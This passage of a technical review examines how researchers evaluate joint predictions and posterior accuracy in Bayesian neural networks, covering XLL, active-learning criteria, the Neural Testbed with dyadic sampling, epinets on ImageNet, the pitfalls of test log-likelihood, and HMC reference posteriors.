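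Suppose there is one test point, the noise variance is 1, and there are two candidates to choose from. The first lies at the edge of the data, and its function value has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 with the value at the test point. The second has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. TIG is 0.80 nats for the first candidate and 0.35 for the second, so it ranks the more uncertain point higher. MIG is 0.004 nats for the first and 0.19 for the second, so it ranks the point more relevant to the test point higher.

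MIG goes wrong when a model selects several points at once, because it scores each point as if the others were not there. For example, the pool might also contain a duplicate of the second candidate, and a third candidate with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the test point but none with the second. MIG gives the duplicate 0.19 nats and the third candidate 0.10, so selecting by MIG measures the same place twice. Batch marginal information gain (BatchMIG) scores the whole selection together, replacing r² with the share of the test point's variance that all the selected outcomes jointly explain. The second candidate and its duplicate together provide 0.28 nats, while the second and third candidates provide 0.35. Scoring these pairs correctly requires the right correlations within the pool as well as between the pool and the test point.

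Wang and colleagues found that BatchMIG used data more efficiently than TIG, which tended to choose points at the boundary. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result for a wider range of models. Their criterion, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), treats the test point as a random draw from a target distribution. It led to better predictions than BALD, a popular criterion that measures information about the model's parameters regardless of which inputs matter.

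Hübotter and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the correlations themselves help. They fine-tuned image classifiers on a few examples chosen from a large labelled set. One target was the first ten categories of the CIFAR-100 image collection. One of their criteria picks the candidate whose predictive correlations with the targets have the highest sum. It beat random selection and every earlier method they tested.

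If each model in an active learning comparison chose its own data and then made its own predictions, a model with poor correlations could still win because it predicts better in general. Wang and colleagues therefore separated selection from prediction. The model under test, called the selection model, chooses the points. A prediction model, the same for every selection model, then learns from those points and predicts the test outcomes, so any difference in the final score must come from the choice of data. According to the repository's notes, this separation also saves work, since one can run all rounds of selection first and try several prediction models on the results later.

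### Agreement on synthetic data

Seven models took part. One was the deep ensemble, and the other six arrive at their correlations in different ways:

- A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel computes them from a formula. For some of the real datasets, a sparse version approximates the formula with a small set of representative points.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws networks from the posterior by a simulation that would become exact if it ran long enough.
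- Two variational networks fit a simpler distribution to the posterior over the weights. Bayes by Backprop treats the weights as independent, while noisy natural gradient allows some dependence between them.
- A functional network fits a distribution over functions instead of weights.
- Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and treats each resulting network as a draw.

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.762 between the metacorrelation of these models and the log-likelihood of the prediction model after BatchMIG selection. Models with more accurate correlations thus tended to select more useful data. The strength of this tendency is uncertain, because a correlation of 0.762 over seven points has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.96.

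The paper plots XLL and XLLR against metacorrelation and active-learning performance but reports no correlation coefficients for these comparisons. From the scatter plots, Wang and colleagues conclude that both scores are reliable proxies for the other two measures. This central claim has less numerical support than the preliminary one about active learning. The plots can show that a clearly bad model scores badly on every measure, but with seven models it is hard to judge by eye whether XLL can distinguish between the good ones.

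### Agreement on real data

The real datasets are standard regression problems, such as predicting concrete's strength from its ingredients, a building's energy needs from its design, or a power plant's output from the weather. According to the repository's notes, the researchers chose each model's settings by its log-likelihood on validation data, which mainly reflects the quality of its marginals. A method that scores badly on XLL might have done better with settings chosen for its correlations.

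The researchers trained two prediction models separately on the selected points. One was a network fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was also among the selection models. The other was a Gaussian process with a neural kernel network, a flexible kernel learned from data by combining simple ones. On real data, this Gaussian process also stood in for the oracle. Its kernel was trained on the training set and the pool together, so it had more information than any selection model. This makes it a strong predictor, but its correlations are still estimates from a fitted model and can't be treated as the known truth.

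The paper doesn't report a rank correlation between XLLR and active learning performance on these datasets, but we can compute one from the average ranks that Wang and colleagues publish. Across the seven models, it is about 0.75 when active learning is scored by log-likelihood and about 0.57 when it is scored by root-mean-square error. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about 3% of the time in the first case and about 10% in the second, so the first result would be surprising but the second could easily be luck.

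Squared error may agree less well with XLLR because it depends only on the prediction model's means. A good choice of points also improves the variances, and that improvement raises the log-likelihood.

Dropout was the worst model overall, and a single bad model can produce much of the agreement in a group this small. If one of seven models comes last in both orderings, removing it lowers a rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.60, or from 0.57 to 0.31. The results therefore support using XLLR to identify a poor method more strongly than using it to choose among the better ones.

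The most striking exception also involves dropout, which scored near the top on the Naval dataset, a record of wear in a ship's gas turbine. Wang and colleagues used Naval when they compared the selection criteria but left it out of the active-learning plots that compare models, so these results don't show whether dropout's correlations were good there. There is some reason to doubt that they were, because the Naval data come from a simulator and contain very little noise. With so little noise to weaken the correlations between outcomes, XLL is more sensitive to errors in the reference marginals.

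### How far the synthetic result carries over

The oracle is a Gaussian process, which favours both the score and some of the models. XLL assumes that outcomes are jointly Gaussian, which is exactly true of these synthetic data but at best roughly true of housing prices or wine ratings. The candidate that is itself a Gaussian process makes predictions of the right form, though its kernel differs from the oracle's. Networks with ReLU units can have a prior close to the one that generated the data. Other experiments have measured how much a method gains when its prior matches the oracle's. A validation in which every model had the wrong prior, or in which the noise had heavy tails, would be closer to ordinary use.

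With a Gaussian process oracle, the true correlations depend only on the inputs, as the formula above shows. On real data, outcomes can also change which inputs seem related. For example, a few measurements might reveal that a material behaves differently above a certain temperature, so that results below that temperature are of little use for predicting results above it. The synthetic test therefore cannot show whether a model learns from outcomes which inputs are related.

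Active learning can make up for some of this, since it works with any data. But BatchMIG uses the correlations between pool points and test points and those among the pool points, while XLL scores those among the test points. If the pool and the test set come from the same source, a model that captures one set of correlations well will probably capture the other. If they differ, as when the pool contains only cheap experiments and the test set only expensive ones, a good XLL on the test set is weaker evidence of how well the model would choose pool points.

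The information criterion that Hübotter and colleagues favour is a closer match than MIG because it measures how much an outcome reveals about all the targets together. MIG ignores the dependence between targets, so replacing it with this criterion would make the task account for the correlations among test points.

Active learning may also fail to distinguish similar models. Hübotter and colleagues prove that selection by a Gaussian process with the right kernel reduces the uncertainty at each target to the minimum that the available data allow, provided that the kernel is smooth enough and further measurements have diminishing returns. They also bound the prediction error for any fixed true function that is regular enough for the kernel, even though the model is then misspecified. A selection model with imperfect correlations can therefore still eventually select good data, and the benchmark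 can only measure how quickly it does so.

*σTransfer* (2026) uses a small language model to choose which examples to label for training a larger one, and compares the result with letting the larger model choose for itself. The task was to sort news articles by topic, starting from 50, 500 or 5,000 labelled examples and adding 250 more by EPIG. The larger model's test log-loss differed by at most a few hundredths of a nat between the two approaches. With differences this small, a benchmark may need many repeated runs to distinguish two selection models.

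### Beyond regression with one output

Wang and colleagues tested only single-output regression with Gaussian noise, but the idea of holding everything except the correlations fixed seems to extend to several outputs. *Residual Correlation as a Diagnostic for Joint-Uncertainty Gains from GP Coregionalisation* (2026) starts from neural networks that predict several quantities at once and treat their errors as independent. Adding a covariance estimated from the errors on held-out parts of the training data left the point predictions unchanged and improved the joint log-likelihood on 13 of 16 datasets, with an average gain of 0.80 nats over all 16. When the networks learned the covariance together with the means, the gain averaged 0.34 nats and was not significantly related to a diagnostic meant to predict it. The paper points out that changes in accuracy also affect the joint score in this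 case. XLL removes this kind of interference by replacing the marginals. The correlations in this experiment are between outputs at the same input, however, so it supports the principle but does not show whether XLL would rank such models correctly.

Classification is harder because there is no simple way to give a model another model's class probabilities while keeping its own dependence between labels. In a Gaussian, the correlations and the marginals are separate parameters, but for labels the marginal probabilities limit how strongly two outcomes can depend on each other. Osband and colleagues cite XLL as related work on regression and present dyadic sampling as extending to classification and high-dimensional inputs. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) adopted their approach and extended it to larger batches with more distinct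 inputs.

Transductive active learning has been easier to extend to classification, because mutual information does not require Gaussian outcomes. In fine-tuning experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, their criterion found images from the target categories at more than twice the rate of a search for the most similar images, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate.

One reason Wang and colleagues gave for wanting a score was the computation required for active learning, which retrains the model after every round of selection. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies active learning to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables of data. These newer models take the labelled examples as part of their input, so they can make predictions without retraining. To value a candidate, the method adds it to the examples with each possible label in turn and calculates how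 much information its label would give about a target's label. The value is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction for the target. With these models, the downstream task could take little enough computation to run directly, which would weaken the case for a proxy.

Kirsch and colleagues propose a similar test for Bayesian neural networks. Instead of retraining after each new label, they keep a fixed set of networks drawn from the posterior and weight each one by the probability it gave to the labels observed so far. The updated predictions then depend entirely on the model's joint predictions, so retraining cannot remove errors in the dependence between outcomes. This would be a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues ran, but it may be too strict for current methods. After first experiments with dropout on handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues doubted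 that such updates are feasible for networks with many parameters.

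## Joint log-loss in the Neural Testbed and on real data

XLL assumes Gaussian outcomes, so it cannot rank classifiers. For classification, Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed, an open-source benchmark that scores joint predictions directly and keeps each model's own marginals. Random neural networks generate its problems, so the true label probabilities are known. The score is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's prediction, for one label or for ten labels jointly.

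### Problems drawn from random networks

Each problem starts with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and random weights. Dividing its outputs by a temperature and converting the results to probabilities gives the chance of each of two labels at any input. At a temperature of 0.01 most labels are almost certain, while at 0.5 many are noisy. The benchmark covers three temperatures and seven training-set sizes, from one example to 1,000.

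After a model has trained, the benchmark estimates the KL divergence by averaging log(p/q) over 1,000 randomly drawn test batches. Here p is the probability that the true network assigns to a batch's labels, and q is the probability that the model assigns to them.

The benchmark computes q by drawing 1,000 networks from the model's approximate posterior, multiplying the label probabilities within each network, and averaging the products. If there were only two networks, and they gave the label "1" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at some input, the marginal prediction would be 0.5. The probability of two 1s at that input would be (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 rather than 0.5² = 0.25, because a first label of 1 makes the first network more likely.

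The joint log-loss of a batch therefore equals the sum of ten one-label losses for a model that updates its predictions after each label. A single network's predictions stay the same after each label, so its expected joint KL divergence is exactly ten times its marginal KL divergence. A model that combines several plausible networks can do better, provided the labels in a batch carry information about each other.

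### Equal marginals, unequal joint predictions

Osband and colleagues compared seven methods. Four of them are a single network, a deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop. A hypermodel is a network that turns a random input into the weights of another network. An ensemble with prior functions adds a fixed random network to each member and trains only the rest, so that the members keep disagreeing where there are no data. Langevin sampling simulates the posterior with noisy training steps and would become exact with unlimited computation. The researchers tuned every method on the marginal KL divergence plus a tenth of the joint one. The results, in nats, were:

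| Method | Accuracy | Marginal KL | Joint KL, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

No method was significantly better than a well-tuned single network on the marginal score, but three clearly were on the joint score. The deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop gained almost nothing on the joint score from their extra networks. The single network's joint score should be about 1.29, ten times its marginal score. Its measured joint score is 0.08 higher, which gives a rough idea of the estimation error. This error is small compared with the lead of the best three methods.

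The comparison favours the ensemble with prior functions because, according to the paper's appendix, its fixed networks came from exactly the same random process as the true networks. A user with real data could not arrange this, so the improvement from 1.356 to 1.015 probably overstates what prior functions would achieve elsewhere. The researchers partly addressed this concern by changing the activation function and width of the true networks without retuning the methods. Joint scores stayed highly correlated across these variations, while marginal scores sometimes became negatively correlated. However, all the variants were still small random networks.

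### Predicting success in decisions

To test whether the joint score matters for decisions, Osband and colleagues used the same kind of random network to build a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an action and learns only from the rewards of the actions tried. The main version had 1,000 actions, each a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the random network set each action's chance of paying out. The player used Thompson sampling. At each step it drew one network from the model's approximate posterior, took the action that network predicted was most likely to pay out, and added the outcome to the training data. The researchers measured regret, the expected reward lost over 50,000 steps compared with always taking the best action.

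The correlation between joint KL divergence and regret was 0.69, with a 90% interval from 0.62 to 0.75. For marginal KL divergence it was −0.12, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.09. The researchers measured both divergences on the two-dimensional benchmark, so joint KL divergence predicted performance in a much larger space.

The contrast is weaker evidence against the marginal score than it looks. Langevin sampling was too slow for the bandit, and the six remaining methods had marginal scores between 0.128 and 0.130. That range is too narrow for the marginal score to correlate much with anything. The result shows that methods with nearly equal marginal scores can make very different decisions, but not that a large difference in marginal score would be irrelevant.

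The joint correlation was also computed from only six methods, each run with ten random seeds, so the interval may be too narrow for new methods. The two methods with the best joint scores both had priors that resembled the process that generated the bandit, which would have helped them in both the benchmark and the bandit.

Theory gives a reason to expect the link. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove that perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. A small version of their construction uses two tosses of the trick coin, which always match. A player calls heads or tails for each toss and wins if exactly one call is right. A player who knows that the tosses match can always win by calling heads for one and tails for the other, but one who treats them as independent gives every pair of calls a 50% chance of winning, and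 so can only guess.

A second theorem gives a guarantee for joint predictions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's joint prediction is used to choose the action, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

√(2 × KL)

where KL is the divergence from the exact posterior predictive to the model's joint prediction. The guarantee is demanding. A divergence of 0.005 nats limits the shortfall to 0.1, but one of 0.5 nats allows a shortfall of 1, which is no guarantee at all. In the testbed, the single network's joint score is 0.42 nats worse than Langevin sampling's, so its divergence from the exact posterior predictive is at least 0.42, and the bound allows a shortfall of 0.92. The correlation with regret therefore has to come from experiment. The theorem also covers only decisions about the labels that were scored, so a good score on one kind of batch does not guarantee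 good decisions about another.

### Dyadic sampling

Ten random inputs often lie close enough together in two dimensions for one label to be informative about another, but they rarely do in many dimensions. Osband and colleagues demonstrated this problem with logistic regression, comparing a model that used the correct prior with one that always gave both labels a probability of 1/2. With five or more input dimensions, the first model's KL divergence was still more than half the second's, even with batches of 10,000 random inputs.

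Dyadic sampling draws two inputs at random, called anchor points, then fills the batch by repeatedly choosing one of them with equal probability. All but about one in 512 batches of ten will contain both anchors. Labels at the same anchor can depend strongly on each other, while labels at different anchors may be nearly independent, so the batch tests whether a model gets both cases right.

Take a batch of four tosses from the bag of coins with unknown probabilities of heads. Coin A lands heads twice and coin B lands tails twice. Three forecasters give these outcomes the following probabilities:

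- One treats every toss as independent, with a 50% chance of heads, and gives them (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, for a log-loss of 2.77.
- One correctly treats the coins as separate. Two heads from an unknown coin have probability 1/3, as do two tails, so the product is 1/9, for a log-loss of 2.20.
- One wrongly assumes that both coins share the same unknown probability of heads, p. Averaging p²(1 − p)² over all values of p gives 1/30, for a log-loss of 3.40.

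All three have identical marginals. The next table gives their expected log-losses over all possible outcomes, for three ways of choosing the four coins.

| Batch | Independent tosses | Separate coins (correct) | One shared probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different coins | 2.773 | 2.773 | 2.974 |
| One coin, four times | 2.773 | 2.522 | 2.522 |
| Two coins, twice each | 2.773 | 2.659 | 2.823 |

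The correct forecaster ranks first alone only on the batch with two coins. It ties with the forecaster that ignores dependence when the batch has four different coins, and with the forecaster that assumes dependence everywhere when the batch has a single coin.

Osband and colleagues found the same pattern in high-dimensional logistic regression, where dyadic batches of ten distinguished the correct model from both kinds of faulty model. They then extended the Neural Testbed to 100 input dimensions. With random batches of ten, the joint scores no longer added anything to the marginal scores. With dyadic batches, large differences returned, in roughly the same order as the original two-dimensional benchmark. The advantage of prior functions, which had seemed to vanish in higher dimensions, also returned, and it persisted up to larger training sets as the dimension grew.

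Two anchors are enough for a Gaussian process, which is fully determined by its means and pairwise covariances, but they are not enough in general. Suppose the labels at inputs A and B are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label at C is always their product. Any two of these labels are independent, so a model that treats all three as independent gets the best possible dyadic score, even though any two labels determine the third. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large random ones, and they present the method as a heuristic.

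### From KL divergence to held-out labels

On real data, nobody knows the true probability p in log(p/q). Osband and colleagues assume that the test label was certain, so p is 1 and the score becomes −log q, the joint log-loss. They applied it to ten standard datasets, including handwritten digits, small photographs, wine ratings and credit records. For each dataset, they trained models on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples as well as on the full training set.

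The results on real data resembled those on the testbed. After tuning, no method was significantly better than a single network on marginal log-loss, but the joint log-losses differed widely. Across the seven methods, the joint log-losses on the testbed and on real data had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The correlation was also significant within each dataset except Iris, a small set of flower measurements.

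This is good evidence that a method's joint score on synthetic problems predicts its joint score on real ones. It does not independently confirm that the real-data score ranks uncertainty correctly, because both scores rely on repeated inputs, and the repetition could bias both.

Repeating inputs has a different effect on real data. In the testbed, a repeated input receives a freshly drawn label each time, so noisy inputs produce mixed labels. A dataset has only one label per test input, so every repetition has the same label. For example, if annotators label an image "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, and the image fills five places in a batch, a correct model treats the five labels as independent draws and has an expected log-loss of 5 × 0.50 = 2.50, whereas a model that wrongly treats the label as fixed but unknown has an expected log-loss of 0.50. Joint log-loss therefore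 ranks the model that mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty above the correct one.

Osband and colleagues defend the assumption that labels are certain by noting that a single network is highly accurate on all ten datasets, which would be impossible if the labels were very noisy. This argument is more convincing for handwritten digits than for wine ratings, where tasters can disagree. Even when the network is accurate on a dataset, much of the remaining log-loss may come from the few images whose labels are ambiguous.

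### The epinet on ImageNet

Large ensembles improve joint predictions but require training many networks. Osband and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. It is based on the epistemic neural network, their term for a network with an additional random input called the epistemic index. Variation in the prediction as the index changes represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. Any Bayesian neural network is an epistemic neural network, and so is a deep ensemble, where the index selects a member.

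The researchers' own design, the epinet, is a small network added to an ordinary one. It takes the ordinary network's internal features and the index as inputs, and its output is added to the ordinary network's output. Part of the epinet is trainable, and part is a fixed random network that serves as a prior function. The epinet learns to make joint predictions even though it trains on the usual marginal loss. The researchers prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, a version of this training converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the index's dimension grows. For deep classifiers, they rely on experiments.

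The largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained four sizes of ResNet, a standard image classifier. They then froze the ResNets' weights and attached epinets. They compared the combined models with ensembles of up to 100 copies of the smallest ResNet and with several existing uncertainty methods, using joint log-loss on dyadic batches of ten.

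| Method | Marginal log-loss | Joint log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with epinet | About the same as the ResNet alone | Best by a wide margin |
| Ensemble of up to 100 ResNets | Improves less with total size than a single larger ResNet does | Improves more with size than a single ResNet, but stays well behind the epinet |
| MIMO, several subnetworks in one network | Better than the ResNet | No gain beyond that from better marginals |
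| Dropout, averaged over ten passes | Slightly better than the ResNet | Noticeably better than the ResNet |

A ResNet with an epinet has fewer parameters than two ResNets. Making joint predictions takes many passes through the epinet, but even 1,000 passes account for less than half of total computation. The epinet also beat an ensemble of 100 on the Neural Testbed, which scores predictions against known probabilities, so that result does not depend on assuming that labels are certain.

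### What repeated inputs test

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that joint log-likelihood adds little to marginal scores. Their batches consisted of random points, and random batches also failed to separate the methods in the 100-dimensional testbed. Joint scores separated the methods when the inputs were close together, as in two dimensions, or repeated. Whether joint log-loss is informative therefore depends on how one draws the batch.

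A model can greatly improve its dyadic score on real data without gaining any information about how different images relate to each other. Suppose a model takes its marginal predictions from an ordinary network and adds the rule that identical inputs always have identical labels. If the network's average log-loss per image is ℓ, its average log-loss on a batch of ten is 10ℓ. With the rule, only the first label for each of the two anchors adds to the loss, so the total is about 2ℓ, a reduction of about 80%.

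Osband and colleagues recognise that a "cheating" model could exploit the repetition, so they reran the ImageNet test with randomly cropped and flipped copies of each anchor, all carrying the original label. Every method's joint log-loss rose, but the epinet kept its large lead, so that lead does not depend on exact repetition. However, the copies still show the same object in the same photograph, and a model can recognise them as related without learning, for example, that two breeds of dog are easy to confuse for the same reason.

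Another of their experiments suggests that the score improves when uncertainty is shifted from aleatoric to epistemic. Rescaling the epinet's outputs after training to make the predictions at each index value more confident improved all the scores, joint log-loss the most. Greater confidence at each index value implies less label noise, which helps when every repeated label is the same. The rescaling may also have corrected real underconfidence, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

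Whether this is the relevant kind of dependence varies by application. A bandit player can try the same action many times and must judge whether a poor result was bad luck or a sign that the action is bad. Repeated inputs test this judgment. However, the evidence linking dyadic scores to bandit performance is indirect. The reported correlation of 0.69 comes from random batches in two dimensions, and the argument for dyadic batches is that they rank the methods similarly.

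A chemist choosing which compounds to test, or a researcher choosing which images to label, seldom measures the same input twice. They need to know what the result for one input implies about a different one. Two randomly drawn anchors will usually be too far apart to test whether a model captures this, so a dyadic score mainly penalises a model for predicting a connection where there is none, and seldom rewards it for predicting a real one. Batches of distinct but related inputs, like the ones in XLL, better match these decisions, although someone must first decide which inputs are related.

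## Test log-likelihood and the accuracy of a Bayesian posterior

Researchers also use held-out log-likelihood to judge how accurately a method approximates a Bayesian posterior. The model, the prior and the training data determine the exact posterior, which methods such as dropout and Bayes by Backprop approximate. Papers that introduce a new method often present its higher test log-likelihood as evidence that it approximates the posterior more accurately than competing methods. Deshpande and colleagues cite 16 examples. The KL identity links the score to the distance from the true distribution, and even the exact posterior can predict badly, so the identity does not justify this inference.

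### When false confidence pays off

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained small networks on 80 noisy points from a cubic curve, with no training inputs between −1 and 1. They compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which they treated as the ground truth. HMC simulates a particle moving through the space of network weights, where it spends more time in regions of higher posterior density. Probabilistic backpropagation, a cruder method, gave the same mean predictions as HMC but much narrower predictive distributions. Its average test log-likelihood was still higher, at −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC.

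HMC scored lower because its predictions were more uncertain in the gap, where a quarter of the test inputs lay. If the whole difference of 0.17 nats arose there, it would amount to 0.68 nats per point in the gap, which is roughly what a Gaussian forecast loses when its mean is right but its standard deviation is three times too large. HMC's uncertainty was nevertheless correct given the prior, which allows functions that bend sharply between −1 and 1, because no data rule those functions out. Probabilistic backpropagation scored higher with unjustifiably confident predictions because the true curve happens to be almost flat in the gap.

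On a second dataset, Yao and colleagues chose a curve that varies about as much as the prior expects, with only two training points in the middle. HMC scored −1.40, and probabilistic backpropagation scored worst, at −106.78. The score was a reasonable but not reliable guide to the quality of the approximation here. Black-box α-divergence, another approximation, scored −5.41 and beat an ensemble's −6.65, although its root-mean-square error was twice the ensemble's.

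Yao and colleagues conclude that test log-likelihood doesn't separate the quality of the model from the quality of the inference. They expect tests based on active learning to have the same problem. Such tests, including the one used to validate XLL, can show that a model's correlations are useful, but not that they match those of the exact posterior.

### Wider posteriors with better scores

For a neural network, even the reference posterior is an approximation. Deshpande and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear regressions whose exact posterior has a formula.

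In one example, the model assumes a constant noise variance of 1, but the actual variance rises with the input and averages about 1.8. From 100 data points, the exact posterior gives the slope a 95% interval of [0.63, 1.07], so an analyst would conclude that the input affects the outcome. A simple Gaussian approximation matches this posterior almost perfectly. Each increase in the approximation's variance, up to a factor of 30, took it further from the exact posterior and raised its test log-likelihood. The highest-scoring version had an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an analyst who chose the approximation by its score would no longer conclude that the input affects the outcome.

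The wider posterior scores better because its excess uncertainty about the slope makes up for the noise missing from the model. A model's predictive variance is its noise variance plus its uncertainty about the regression line. Judging by the intervals, predictive variance averages about 1.02 for the exact posterior and about 1.7 for the widest approximation, which is much closer to the actual variance of 1.8.

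Tuning a method by test log-likelihood can unintentionally inflate a posterior in this way. SWAG is a popular method that keeps an optimiser moving around the best solution and fits a Gaussian to the solutions it visits. Users have to choose the learning rate, and a higher rate spreads these solutions more widely. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and tried five learning rates between 0.001 and 10. The highest rate gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation to the exact posterior. The exact interval for the slope was [−1.96, −1.79], while SWAG's interval at the highest rate was [−4.46, 0.74], about 30 times as wide.

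The problem can also occur when the model is correct. In another example, the researchers drew ten data points from a linear model and fitted a model with the correct form and noise level. Approximations with four and five times the variance of the best-fitting one had higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, by more than the sampling error. Increasing the variance further lowered the log-likelihood. With so few data points, the exact posterior is centred away from the true parameters, and a moderately wider distribution puts more probability near them. The choice of true parameters probably contributed a little, since they lie in the outermost 2.5% of the prior.

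### Three distances

Deshpande and colleagues explain these results by separating three distances:

- The distance from the approximate predictive distribution to the truth, which test log-likelihood estimates up to a constant.
- The distance from the approximate predictive distribution to the exact posterior predictive.
- The distance from the approximate posterior to the exact posterior.

A coin can show all three. Suppose that the coin is fair, but the forecaster considers every probability of heads equally plausible. The first toss lands heads. The exact posterior now favours high probabilities and predicts heads with probability 2/3. A useless approximation ignores the toss and still predicts 1/2. The KL divergences, in nats, are:

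| Distance | Exact posterior | Approximation that ignores the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution to the truth | 0.059 | 0 |
| Predictive distribution to the exact predictive | 0 | 0.057 |
| Posterior to the exact posterior | 0 | 0.193 |

Test log-likelihood ranks the useless approximation first, and a larger test set only makes this ranking more certain. But the exact posterior would score 0.057 nats higher on average over many coins whose probabilities of heads vary as the prior assumes. This difference equals the distance between the two predictive distributions. A single dataset is therefore not enough to compare approximate predictive distributions by test log-likelihood, even if it comes from the right model. Researchers can compare them by averaging test log-likelihood over many synthetic datasets, each generated with parameters drawn from the model's prior.

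As the training set grows, an approximation's distance from the truth can also become almost the same as its distance from the exact predictive. This happens because, if the model is correct, the exact posterior normally concentrates on the true parameters and its predictions approach the truth. Deshpande and colleagues credit this argument to an anonymous referee but doubt its practical value, because real models are misspecified and an analyst with so much data that no uncertainty remains has little reason to compute a posterior.

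The argument also works only for approximations that stay wrong as the data accumulate. Suppose outcomes are Gaussian with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1, the prior is flat, and an approximation always doubles the posterior's variance. The exact posterior scores higher on average, by 0.002 nats with ten training points and by less than a millionth of a nat with 1,000. But the approximation has the better expected score for about 22% of training sets, and that share hardly changes as the training sets grow. More data brings both predictions closer to the truth without making the score a more reliable way to identify the exact posterior.

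Two posteriors can differ even when their marginal predictions match perfectly, as they do for the coin known to be fair and the completely unknown coin. Joint predictions can distinguish these two cases, but Deshpande and colleagues expect joint log-likelihood to have a similar weakness as a measure of posterior accuracy, because it also compares predictions with outcomes rather than with the exact posterior.

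### Log-likelihood against squared error

A higher test log-likelihood doesn't guarantee better point predictions either. Deshpande and colleagues generated outcomes along a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. One model had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise. The other assumed Laplace noise, but its intercept was fixed at 0.45 instead of zero. They fitted both models to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000 more.

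| Model | Test log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, Gaussian noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

Sampling error is far too small to explain the disagreement. Since we know the true distribution, we can calculate that a perfect forecast would score −1.347. The first model scores 0.073 nats below that because it gets the shape of the noise wrong, and the second scores 0.042 below because it gets the line wrong. Squared error depends only on the line, so it does not measure the larger of these two errors. The first model is the better choice for a single best guess, but the second may be better for estimating the probability of a large deviation.

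The disagreement can be much larger. Another example compares two Gaussian processes fitted to a noisy sine wave. One recovered the wave, but its noise variance had to be 1.6, 16 times the true value. The other predicted a flat line, with a noise level fitted to the data. The flat line had about twice the root-mean-square error (0.737 against 0.355) but a clearly higher test log-likelihood.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a scoring rule that fits the purpose, such as squared error for means or the Dawid–Sebastiani score for means and variances. They cite a proof that two distributions can be close in KL divergence while their means and variances are arbitrarily far apart, so a small KL divergence does not ensure that a posterior's mean or variance is accurate.

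### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

To measure how accurate an approximation is, researchers need something close to the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to provide this for networks of a practical size. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors, using the full training set at every step. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they ran three independent simulations, called chains, and kept 240 networks from each. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

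They then used two measures to compare the predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC give the highest probability to the same category. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities, averaged over images. If, for one image, HMC gives two categories probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other method gives 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation for that image is 0.1.

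The researchers repeated the comparison on images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. The stochastic-gradient methods in the table are related to HMC but need less computation because they use a small batch of data at each step. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
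| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
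| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Many researchers had regarded deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. On the clean images, the ensemble was about as close to HMC as Langevin sampling was, and clearly closer than mean-field variational inference, which is designed to approximate the posterior.

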